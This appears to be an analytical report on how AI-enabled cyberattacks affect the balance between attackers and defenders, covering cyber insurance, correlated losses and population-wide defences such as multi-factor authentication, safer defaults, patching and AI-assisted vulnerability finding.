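The number of attacks is a poor measure of the balance between attackers and defenders, because it can rise just from more people attacking. Comparing total spending doesn't work well either, because defenders have far more systems to protect than attackers need to break into, and Lohn notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

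The best measure would be how often attackers succeed against similar organisations for a given amount of money on each side. Researchers could ask 500 firms for permission to have testers try to break into them every year, using $50 worth of AI per firm, which is what the Cairn operator spent per breach. Each year the testers would use the best agents available to ordinary criminals at the time. Suppose they broke into 40 firms in the first year. If the firms' security budgets stayed the same, a rise to 80 in the second year would mean the balance had shifted towards attackers, and a fall to 20 would mean it had shifted towards defenders.

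The researchers would need to record the firms' budgets, because firms that halved their break-ins by spending four times as much might have gained nothing from better technology. They would also need to report results separately for firms that install fixes quickly and firms that install them slowly, because the average could stay at 40 break-ins while the first group became much safer and the second much less safe. Firms that agree to such a test probably have better security than those that refuse, so the researchers would have to work hard to recruit firms that rarely think about security.

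Until somebody runs such a test, the number of days organisations remain exposed to known attacks would be a useful substitute. If attackers start using a flaw two days after the fix comes out and a typical firm installs the fix after 14 days, the firm is exposed for 12 days. If attackers come to need only one day but firms only five, the exposure falls to four days, so defenders gain even though attacks are faster. CrowdStrike's 48-hour figure covers only the attackers' side of this comparison. Finding out when firms install fixes is harder, and the slowest firms are often those that keep no record of what software they run.

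## What can insurance do when many losses arrive together?

Firms that are slow to install fixes can at least insure themselves against break-ins. Cyber insurance spreads losses by using premiums from many firms to pay the few that suffer an attack. It can also encourage better security if insurers charge careful firms less or refuse to cover careless ones. Policies also pay for recovery, covering ransom payments, investigations, legal costs, system repairs and income lost while systems are down, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Lost income is usually the largest part of a claim.

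Many insurers have contracts with specialists who repair systems after a break-in, so their customers may get help sooner than other victims. But if a wave of attacks overloads the specialists, claims for lost income will grow.

### The cost of being ready for a bad year

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a $100,000 claim. Claims cost $10 million in an average year, or $1,000 per policy. If break-ins are independent, claims will rarely exceed $13 million, so a premium of $1,500 would almost always cover them.

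Now suppose attackers find a flaw in software that many of the customers use, and break into 20 per cent of all the insurer's customers. The insurer owes $200 million, which is 20 times what it pays out in an average year and more than 13 years of premiums. Selling more policies doesn't help if the new customers use the same software.

The long-run average cost of such an event is manageable. If it happens once in 50 years, it adds $4 million a year to average claims, or $400 per policy. But the insurer needs the whole $200 million in the year it happens, and investors want to be paid for putting that money at risk. If they ask for 8 per cent a year on top of their expected losses, this adds another $16 million a year, or $1,600 per policy. The premium would then have to be at least $3,000, with two-thirds of it covering the risk of many losses arriving together.

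Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI and the law* that AI agents make simultaneous losses more likely, because an agent can repeat one attack against thousands of firms with the same weakness with little extra effort. Their example is a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026, which an agent apparently carried out entirely by itself. The agent got in through passwords that nobody had changed and a flaw that already had a fix. Many firms have similar weaknesses, but Sysdig described only one victim, so the case does not show that losses were already arriving together.

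### Who could cover the difference

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, often for less than it would cost them to hold all the money themselves. A reinsurer can use the same $200 million to back policies against a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan, because both are unlikely to happen in the same year. If the money backs four unrelated risks, each group of policyholders has to pay only about a quarter of the $1,600 per policy.

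Reinsurance spreads risk less well for cyberattacks, because a reinsurer may cover insurers in ten countries whose customers all use the same software. Hitesh Joshi, the head of the Indian reinsurer GIC Re, raised this problem at a conference described in Business Standard's *AI poses new risks, makes assessment more complex* (2026). Speakers there also noted that a major catastrophe can use up reinsurers' money and push up prices. An insurer might therefore struggle to replace its cover just after a wave of attacks, when more were likely.

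Insurers can use catastrophe bonds to share losses with outside investors, who hand over money in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The insurer Beazley arranged the first such bond for cyberattacks in January 2023. It was worth $45 million and would pay out if claims from an attack on Beazley's customers passed $300 million.

An insurer could combine these arrangements. The table shows one way to divide the $200 million loss, using invented amounts.

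| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $20 million | The insurer |
| Next $80 million | Reinsurers |
| Next $40 million | Investors in a catastrophe bond |
| Last $60 million | The government, if it has agreed to; otherwise the insurer |

Contracts for the middle layers often pay only when losses from a single event pass a threshold, and it isn't obvious what counts as one event when the attackers act independently. Suppose 300 operators use the same flaw to break into 2,000 firms over four months, and each break-in costs the insurer $100,000. If the break-ins count as one event, the insurer can claim for everything above the first $20 million. If they count as 2,000 events, none reaches $20 million and the insurer gets nothing. The insurer could instead buy cover for its total claims in a year, which avoids arguments about whether the attacks were connected.

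The last layer needs a public backstop, a government promise to pay for losses too large for the private market. Artzt and deVadoss point to nuclear power as a precedent. No insurer in the 1950s would accept unlimited liability for a nuclear accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The United States has also shared insurers' losses from terrorism since 2002, and the Treasury confirmed in 2016 that this could include cyber insurance. But the terrorism program covers only attempts to coerce the population or influence the government, so a wave of thefts for money would not qualify, however large.

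Governments may end up paying even without a formal backstop. In 2025, an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, and the British government guaranteed the company a loan of up to £1.5 billion. Rescues like this can create moral hazard, because a large firm that expects one has less reason to buy insurance or improve its security.

A formal backstop creates moral hazard too, since insurers might sell cover to badly protected firms if taxpayers would pay for the worst year's losses. Governments can reduce this risk by charging insurers for the backstop and making them bear a substantial share of every loss. They can also try to make large losses less likely. A June 2026 executive order requires the US Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse to look for software flaws and coordinate the release of fixes, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent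 backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

### Excluding attacks by states

Insurers can also limit their losses by refusing to cover certain events. The drug company Merck tested one such exclusion after the 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost it about $1.4 billion by its own estimate. Its property insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by governments, and the American government had blamed Russia for the attack.

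A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover an attack on a company through accounting software. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case. They had used much the same policy wording for decades without updating it for computer attacks.

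Lloyd's, the London market where many insurers sell specialist cover, had already told its members to write clearer rules. From 31 March 2023, new and renewed cyber policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly damaged a country's security or its ability to function, and had to set out how the insurer and customer would decide which state was responsible.

That decision is difficult when states and criminals use the same tools. Investigators who find ARTEX on a victim's network, for example, learn little about who sent it. Lloyd's predicted in an older report, *GenAI Transforming the cyber landscape*, that generative AI would probably make attackers better at avoiding identification.

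Under the Lloyd's Market Association's 2021 model clauses, the first consideration was whether the government of the country where the computers were located blamed another state for an attack. The American and British governments took about eight months to formally blame Russia for NotPetya, but a firm that can't operate may need money within weeks. Officials of the same government may also disagree, as they did after the Binance theft. The clauses let insurers rely on a reasonable inference in the meantime, but the customer may dispute it, and in court the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies.

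Even a perfect way to identify attackers would not solve the insurer's problem. If criminals cause the $200 million loss, the exclusion doesn't apply and the insurer still owes the full amount. The exclusion probably wouldn't apply to the ConnectWise campaign either, even though Microsoft blames a group aligned with China, because the campaign did not stop a country from functioning.

Insurers could base an exclusion on the size or cause of the event instead. Reuters reported in August 2026 that some were discussing exclusions for cases where a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. This might work when a model that the victims use fails. For attacks, it would be as hard to apply as an exclusion for states, because victims rarely know which models an attacker used.

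Most insurers were explaining how their existing cyber policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. Other types of policy changed more. Artzt and deVadoss report that since January 2026 the standard American form for general liability insurance, which covers harm to other people, has let insurers exclude generative AI. So a firm without a separate cyber policy may find that its other policies don't cover an attack by an AI agent.

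### How large a loss could be

No cyberattack has yet caused a loss that threatened the whole insurance market, so insurers estimate the worst case from hypothetical scenarios. Lloyd’s (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts businesses around the world. They estimated that the attack would reduce world output over five years by $2.2 trillion in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

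Lloyd's estimated the probabilities of the scenario's three versions at 3.32, 0.50 and 0.12 per cent, or about 4 per cent in total. It described these as the chances over the next five years, but also called the mildest version a one-in-30-year event, which would make 3.32 per cent an annual probability. An insurer using the scenario would need to know which was meant, because if all the figures are annual, the chance of such an attack within five years is about 18 per cent rather than 4.

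Insurers would owe only a small part of these economy-wide losses, but even the mildest version comes to almost 150 times the nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums they collected worldwide in 2025. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that American banks also warned the Treasury Secretary that advanced AI models could endanger the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of those systems, Fedwire, moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives couldn't handle all of its transactions.

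Operators with few resources are unlikely to bring down Fedwire, so the scenario is a poor guide to the most likely effect of mass misuse. Insurers may instead see more attritional losses, which are frequent claims of modest size. Help Net Security's *What insurers expect from cyber risk in 2026* (2026) reports that the risk-modelling company CyberCube expected these losses to grow through stolen passwords, insecure networks and coercion. Insurance handles such claims well, as long as they don't all come at once and premiums keep up with them.

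An accident in November 2026 gives some idea of the cost when a widely used service fails. A mistake during a network upgrade disrupted Microsoft 365 in more than 70 countries for up to 38 hours. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) gives the range of estimates for the insured loss. CyberCube thought the loss might be below $100 million. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار* reports that the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million. Even the highest estimate is less than 5 per cent of a year's premiums.

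An attack that reached as many companies as the Microsoft 365 outage could cost insurers much more. Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* explains that most policies would pay for the outage only if they covered accidental failures at an outside supplier. Companies could also switch to other ways of communicating, and nobody lost or leaked data. Many more policies cover attacks than accidental failures, and an attacker might destroy data that takes weeks to restore.

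### Falling prices and rising claims

Cyber insurance prices fell by another 4 per cent worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to an index from the insurance broker Marsh reported in ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026). They had been falling since 2023. Insurers would probably charge more if they expected attack agents to cause much larger losses.

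The fall in prices is weak evidence that the danger was small. Prices fell for most kinds of business insurance, which ECO attributes to plentiful capital, cheaper reinsurance and strong competition. *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that in May Lloyd's rated its members' cyber prices as only marginally adequate and weakening rapidly. Rachel Turk, its chief of performance and strategy, said that without past catastrophes to learn from, insurers' assumptions about them are "widely open to interpretation". Lloyd's has begun developing four new cyber scenarios after feedback that the existing ones might no longer be relevant.

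Claims were becoming more frequent and more expensive by the summer. But when Dyson (2026) asked insurers about AI agents causing claims on a mass scale, Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel replied, "We haven't necessarily seen it so much yet."

Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Marsh's Meredith Schnur attributed a significant number of them to AI. The increase is too large to be chance, but two fortnights are too few to establish a trend, and Marsh may have had more clients by October. The October fortnight began three days after the ConnectWise attack and included the release of the PHP fixes, so some of the rise may have come from a few shared weaknesses. That would matter more to insurers than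 an equal rise in unrelated incidents, because a worse shared flaw could cause a much larger jump.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Researchers have found little sign that insurers reduce break-ins in practice, although in theory they have a strong reason to, because they pay for them. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, reviewed how insurers assess customers, require precautions and help after an attack. They doubted that the assessments and requirements had improved security much, partly because insurers were competing for customers. An insurer that requires two-factor authentication may lose a customer to one that doesn't.

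Josephine Wolff similarly argued in her book *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) that insurers could not do for computer security what fire insurers had done for buildings, because they lacked reliable data on which precautions prevent losses. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues had found that some American insurers charged a flat rate regardless of a customer's security.

After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require two-factor authentication and secure backups. Claims later fell as a share of premiums, but prices had also risen sharply, which lowers that share even if customers suffer just as many break-ins. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims, doubling its prices cuts the share from 70 to 35 per cent when claims stay the same.

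There is better evidence that some of the required precautions work. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Firms that hardened their systems by applying secure standard settings were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. But careful firms tend to do many things well, so hardening may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't show that insurers persuaded anyone to harden their systems. An insurer could test this by offering a random half of its customers a discount for installing urgent fixes within five days, then comparing break-ins in the two halves.

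Falling prices make it harder for insurers to maintain strict requirements. In Britain, prices for medium-sized businesses were down 12 per cent in early 2026, and Marsh's Serena France-Hayhurst told Dyson that insurers were competing especially hard for first-time buyers. AXA XL said it still turned down customers when the price was too low for the risk. Some insurers also scan customers' systems from outside for flaws. This could be more useful than an annual questionnaire, because an insurer that finds an unpatched system can warn the customer before an attack agent finds it.

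### Paying ransoms

Ransomware accounts for about 60 per cent of the value of large cyber claims, according to research by the insurer Allianz cited in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026). If the ransom is $200,000 and rebuilding the systems would cost $500,000, paying seems to save the insurer $300,000, provided the criminals keep their word. But the ransom may fund attacks on other firms, and other insurers may have to cover those losses.

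*Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and colleagues, 2023), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay, although critics blame insurance for encouraging ransomware. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs and colleagues, 2023) studied 481 attacks in the Netherlands and likewise found that insurance didn't affect how often victims paid. However, insured victims who paid handed over 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims who paid. Victims with usable backups were far less likely to pay, so an insurer that insists on backups may reduce criminals' income more than one that bargains over the ransom.

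Agents may also make ransom payments pointless. The agent in the Sysdig case created an encryption key, displayed it once and discarded it, so no ransom could have recovered the data. If more agents make such mistakes, insurers will pay less in ransoms but more for lost data and income.

### Firms with no insurance

Many firms have no cyber insurance, so it can't help them when losses arrive. Cyber insurance makes up less than 1 per cent of the world's property and casualty premiums, and North America accounted for 69 per cent of cyber premiums in 2024. Some of the best-known victims of 2025 had too little cover or none. Jaguar Land Rover's smaller suppliers lost sales because the carmaker had stopped production, even though nobody had broken into the suppliers' own systems. Insurers have since created policies for suppliers in that position.

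Small firms are difficult to insure well. If a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a break-in costing $10,000, its expected loss is $100 a year. A proper check of its security could easily cost more than that, so an insurer has to either sell the policy with hardly any checks or not sell it. A discount for better security wouldn't achieve much, because halving the firm's risk would save the insurer only $50 a year, too little to pay someone to install the firm's software fixes.

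## Which protections make attacks fail for whole populations?

A firm that expects to lose $100 a year to break-ins has little reason to pay someone to install software fixes. But if a million such firms use the same program, its maker could spend $1 million, or $1 per firm, on making the program update itself, and the firms wouldn't have to do anything.

Many of the 2026 attacks began with ordinary weaknesses such as weak passwords, exposed keys and missing security updates, often in neglected systems or at a supplier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI warned that ARTEX can work out which organisations trust each other, break into a weaker one and move on to a more valuable network.

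Each organisation can deal with these weaknesses itself, but in most cases a company or public agency can also deal with them for many organisations at once.

| Weakness | What each organisation can do | What one party can do for many |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or reused passwords | Choose better ones | Login services can require a second proof of identity |
| Services with no password | Close them to outsiders | Software makers can ship them closed |
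| Exposed keys | Keep keys out of public files | Issuers can cancel leaked keys |
| Missing fixes | Install them promptly | Software makers can install them automatically |
| Forgotten systems | Keep a full list | Agencies can scan the internet and warn owners |

Some work can't move to the last column, because nobody outside a firm can decide which employees need access to the payroll, or notice that an old test server still holds real customers' data.

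### A second proof of identity

Multi-factor authentication requires extra proof of identity at login, usually a code or an approval on the user's phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues estimated how well it protects business accounts at Microsoft, where they worked. Specialists examined a sample of accounts that had shown suspicious activity during five months of 2022 and decided which ones attackers had entered. Because many victims change their password and tell nobody, the researchers estimated the total number of compromised accounts with a method that epidemiologists use for under-reported events.

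Researchers estimated that attackers had entered about one in 100 accounts without multifactor authentication and one in 12,700 accounts with it, a 99.2 per cent reduction in risk. In a sample of 7,861 protected accounts on which attackers tried leaked passwords, it stopped 98.6 per cent of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for a dedicated app.

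These figures may be too favourable. Nobody assigned the extra proof at random, so firms that used it may have been more careful in other ways. The specialists also examined only accounts that already looked suspicious, so they would have missed an intruder who behaved like the real user. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra checks stopped every automated attack but only 76 per cent of targeted ones. If agents make targeted attacks cheap, the lower figure will matter more.

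Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in the protection and reported in 2022 that break-ins among them had fallen by half. That is much less than 99 per cent, perhaps because Google was already stopping the easiest attacks by questioning suspicious logins. But a default can still prevent more break-ins in total than protection users have to turn on themselves. For example, if a million accounts each have a 1 per cent risk and a tenth of the users choose protection that is 99 per cent effective, it prevents 990 break-ins. A default that halves everyone's risk prevents 5,000.

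Attackers have found ways around multi-factor authentication. Some intercept the code, while others steal the token that a website issues after a successful login, which lets them in without logging in. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Multi factor authentication is not 99 percent effective* quotes Microsoft's response team on token theft. Microsoft estimated in 2024 that it was detecting about 39,000 token thefts a day, though it was also seeing hundreds of millions of password attacks.

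Agents can also avoid the check by using accounts that belong to software, since a program can't approve a login on a phone. The credential stolen in the ConnectWise case was for such an account. Multi-factor authentication therefore works well against the first row of the table but hardly at all against the third.

### Safer defaults and safer languages

Microsoft Office documents can contain macros, small programs that run inside the document. Criminals used them for years to install malicious software. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Most users did not yet have the main block in June, so criminals were apparently preparing for it.

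Over the same period, however, the number of campaigns that hid malicious software in archives and disk images rose by nearly 175 per cent. Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than infected computers, so its figures show that attackers changed their methods but don't measure how many people were protected.

A default can also fail because owners override it or never install the version that contains it. In early 2017, criminals wiped or held to ransom tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that anyone could open over the internet. Later that year, MongoDB changed its software to accept connections only from the computer it runs on by default. Yet in 2020 an attacker left ransom notes on 22,900 MongoDB databases that still had no password.

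Programmers can keep some flaws out of a product by writing it in a different language. In C and C++, a program can accidentally write outside the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory it has released, and attackers can use these mistakes to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them, partly because the compiler rejects code that might contain one.

The best long-term figures come from Google, which began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 and below 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so their share did not shrink simply because other flaws became more common.

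Google didn't need to rewrite everything because flaws are concentrated in new code. Code gets safer with age as people find and fix its flaws. AI may weaken this pattern by finding flaws that people had missed, such as the decades-old ones in PHP. Even so, most of the flaws that Anthropic has published from its own AI searches of open-source software are memory errors, which safer languages would have prevented.

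Rust helps less against the typical low-resourced operator because it can't stop an agent from logging in with a default password. The ARTEX campaigns used such passwords more visibly than they used memory errors.

### Fixes, warnings and cancelled keys

Automatic updates get fixes to people who would otherwise put them off. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), by Nappa and colleagues, used five years of data from 8.4 million computers to study how fast people installed fixes for 1,593 flaws in ten common programs. By the time attack code appeared for a typical flaw, at most 14 per cent of the vulnerable computers had the fix. Programs that updated themselves received fixes significantly faster.

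But a fix may have to pass through several organisations before it reaches a computer. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an outsider take full control of some Linux servers. The developers of the kernel, the core of Linux, fixed it in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main distributors of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, though not all were necessarily vulnerable. He also saw others scanning for what looked like the same flaw. Even servers with automatic updates switched on could have stayed exposed for two weeks after the kernel was fixed.

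Public agencies can use the same scanning to warn owners. In 2023, the American cybersecurity agency CISA sent 1,754 warnings about systems with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use. Owners fixed, shielded or disconnected the system after 852 of those warnings, or 49 per cent. Some would have done so anyway, and CISA had no comparison group to show how many.

In 2014, researchers led by Zakir Durumeric tested the effect of security warnings by notifying some operators of servers with the Heartbleed flaw before the others. About 39.5 per cent of the warned operators fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8 per cent of those not yet contacted, so the warnings led about one operator in eight to act. This is a useful result for a simple email, but most of the warned operators did not fix the flaw, and many small firms have no published address where anyone reads security warnings.

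The issuer of a leaked key can make it useless by cancelling it. Keys often follow a recognisable pattern, so a site like GitHub can search published code for them and warn the issuer, or block the upload. In 2024, GitHub began blocking recognised keys by default in public projects. The security company GitGuardian still found almost 24 million new passwords and keys in public GitHub code that year. It also found that 70 per cent of those it had detected in 2022, and that were valid then, still worked years later.

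Issuers hesitate to cancel a leaked key because this may shut down a customer's website. But an agent can use a key within seconds of finding it, which leaves little time to ask the customer first. Blocking the upload containing the key is therefore safer than cancelling the key the next day.

Providers can also limit how often anyone can attempt an action. In October, Storm-0940 made about 460 password guesses per account over five days. If the login service had allowed ten wrong guesses per account a day, it would have checked at most 50 of them. A provider can also see patterns that its customers can't. If one login fails at each of 10,000 firms, each firm sees what looks like a typing mistake, but a company that runs the login service for all of them can recognise an attack.

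A spending limit would work similarly for stolen AI keys. If a provider stopped any account that suddenly used ten times its normal amount, thieves could not run up $100,000 in a day on a small customer's key. The limit would sometimes stop an honest customer with a successful new product, so the provider would need staff who could lift it quickly. Providers publish little about how many attacks such limits prevent.

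### Limiting the damage after a break-in

Some protections are meant to limit the damage after an attacker gets in. Backups let a victim restore files without paying a ransom, provided the attacker can't reach the backups. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 per cent of ransomware victims said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57 per cent of those attempts succeeded. The median cost of recovery was $3 million when attackers reached the backups and $375,000 when they did not. Firms with separate backups may have been better prepared in general, so backups probably don't account for the whole difference.

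A cloud storage company could protect millions of customers by keeping every deleted or altered file for 30 days and refusing to erase it sooner, even if an administrator asks. An intruder who took over the administrator's account could then do much less damage. But backups don't stop criminals from publishing or selling stolen data.

Isolation keeps an intruder in one part of a system. A phone, for example, normally stops one app from reading another's data. An attacker who breaks into an isolated program has to find a second flaw to take over the whole machine, and AI is making those flaws cheaper to find. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for them so that they could be fixed. According to Hackaday, the model produced 948 working attacks at about $1,279 each, while a well-known hacking contest used to pay $20,000 for one. At that price, isolation within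 a single computer may soon offer less protection. Valuable data kept on a separate computer would not depend on the same kernel for its protection.

### From found flaws to installed fixes

AI could help most if it repaired software faster than attackers could exploit it. The American defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help to find and fix 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs. Together they found 54 (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11.

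These percentages combine the results of all seven teams, so no single system did as well. The organisers also had tests ready for every planted flaw, whereas maintainers of real programs have to work out whether a proposed fix will break something their users rely on.

According to SRLabs' *AI verification bottleneck*, finding a flaw in open-source software protects no one until the maintainers accept the report, add a fix to the code and release a version that contains it, and users adopt that version. The process can stop at any of these steps. In February 2026, Joe Malcolm (2026) checked some flaws that Anthropic had announced and found that the developers of Ghostscript, a program for handling printed documents, had added a fix to their code but not released it.

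Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers the most detailed figures. Anthropic began the project in April 2026 to give selected companies its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for the open-source work as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
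| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Fixes installed by users | Unknown |

The rows don't form a simple sequence because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, generally without the outside review. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the reported flaws. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, so maintainers were adding about 21 a week. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. The backlog may be smaller because some reports will be duplicates or harmless.

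Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the number of reported flaws fell in November because many turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. He had found a similar mismatch in September. Until Anthropic explains the difference, 629 is best treated as an upper estimate.

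Claude also overrated the severity of the flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

Curl's experience shows why fixes take so long. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent the maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that five were real vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Some of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. The maintainers can't ignore the reports, even though most describe problems no user has ever had, because the same scanner had also found one of curl's worst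 flaws in years.

To protect itself, the curl team refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026, a break announced in Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since 26 October it has also asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws before a fix comes out.

Other projects are under similar pressure. Enquiries to the security team of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

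OpenAI's Daybreak programme tries to reduce this burden by having security engineers check the findings and help write fixes. In the first week of its open-source project, the engineers sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports to 19 software projects, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) by Trail of Bits, the security company that runs the work with OpenAI. A proposed change saves maintainers some effort, though they still have to review it. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for organisations such as local governments, utilities and community banks. This could reach the trailing-edge organisations that most need help, but they have to apply and then find someone to act on the results.

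Google DeepMind's CodeMender also writes fixes, and it contributed 72 of them to open-source projects in its first six months, with people checking each one. It can also rewrite code so that a whole type of mistake becomes harmless. It did this in part of libwebp, an image-display program that attackers had exploited in 2023 to spy on iPhone users.

Fixes come much faster when one company controls the code. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws, while corporate customers had used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Firefox normally updates itself, so those fixes probably reached most users within weeks, although nobody was required to report how many installed them.

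It is harder to tell whether all this work has prevented attacks. In Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), a discussion of VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, Garrity said that far more flaws had been disclosed than a year earlier, but the number that attackers used was not growing. Many of the newly found flaws may therefore be ones attackers would never have bothered to use. Google's count of zero-days rose sharply in August, after the period he studied, so his finding may no longer hold.

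### Defending the target instead of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think protections like these should be the main defence against misuse of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context that a model often lacks. The same request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud. Refusing all such requests would hurt honest users, but accepting them would let a criminal combine several harmless-looking answers into an attack. Email filters, safer browsers and better operating systems work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

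They add that defenders need capable models to find flaws in their own systems. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with earlier tools that found flaws far faster than people could. Those tools were freely available and became a standard part of defence. Restricting access to models, by contrast, relies on a single barrier.

Their email example fits a chatbot better than an attack agent, because an agent makes many requests and the company running the model may see most of the attack. Their argument is stronger for open-weight models that operators run themselves, because then only the target's defences remain.

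Blocking one attack method can help even if attackers switch to another, as they did when Microsoft blocked macros, because the next method usually costs more, or they would have been using it already. Suppose a thief can attack a firm in three ways, costing $4, $60 and $400 per attempt, and each has a 2 per cent chance of bringing in $2,000. An attempt brings in $40 on average, so blocking the $4 method makes the firm unprofitable to attack, even with the other two still available. If the second method cost $10, blocking the first would achieve little. The value of blocking one method therefore depends on how expensive the best remaining method is.

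Old equipment is harder to protect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. A hospital may keep a scanner for 15 years, long after its maker has stopped issuing fixes. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimated in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that even the 500 largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to fix a critical flaw.

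A network provider can sometimes protect unpatched systems. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, added filters against the React2Shell flaw, which protected customers who had not yet installed the fix. Such filters can miss a new version of an attack, and they don't protect equipment whose traffic bypasses the provider.

Changes to security protections can also cause large failures without any attacker. On 5 December, a change Cloudflare made while improving its protection against React2Shell broke part of its network. For about 25 minutes, it failed to deliver many of its customers' websites, which accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic it handles. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software did far more damage in July 2024, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, including ones at hospitals and airlines.

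Attackers can deliberately use the same channels to spread malicious code. NotPetya spread through an ordinary software update. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* describes two campaigns, in September 2025 and June 2026, in which self-copying malicious code spread through the online libraries where programmers get open-source software. A computer that installs every update immediately would also install a malicious update immediately.

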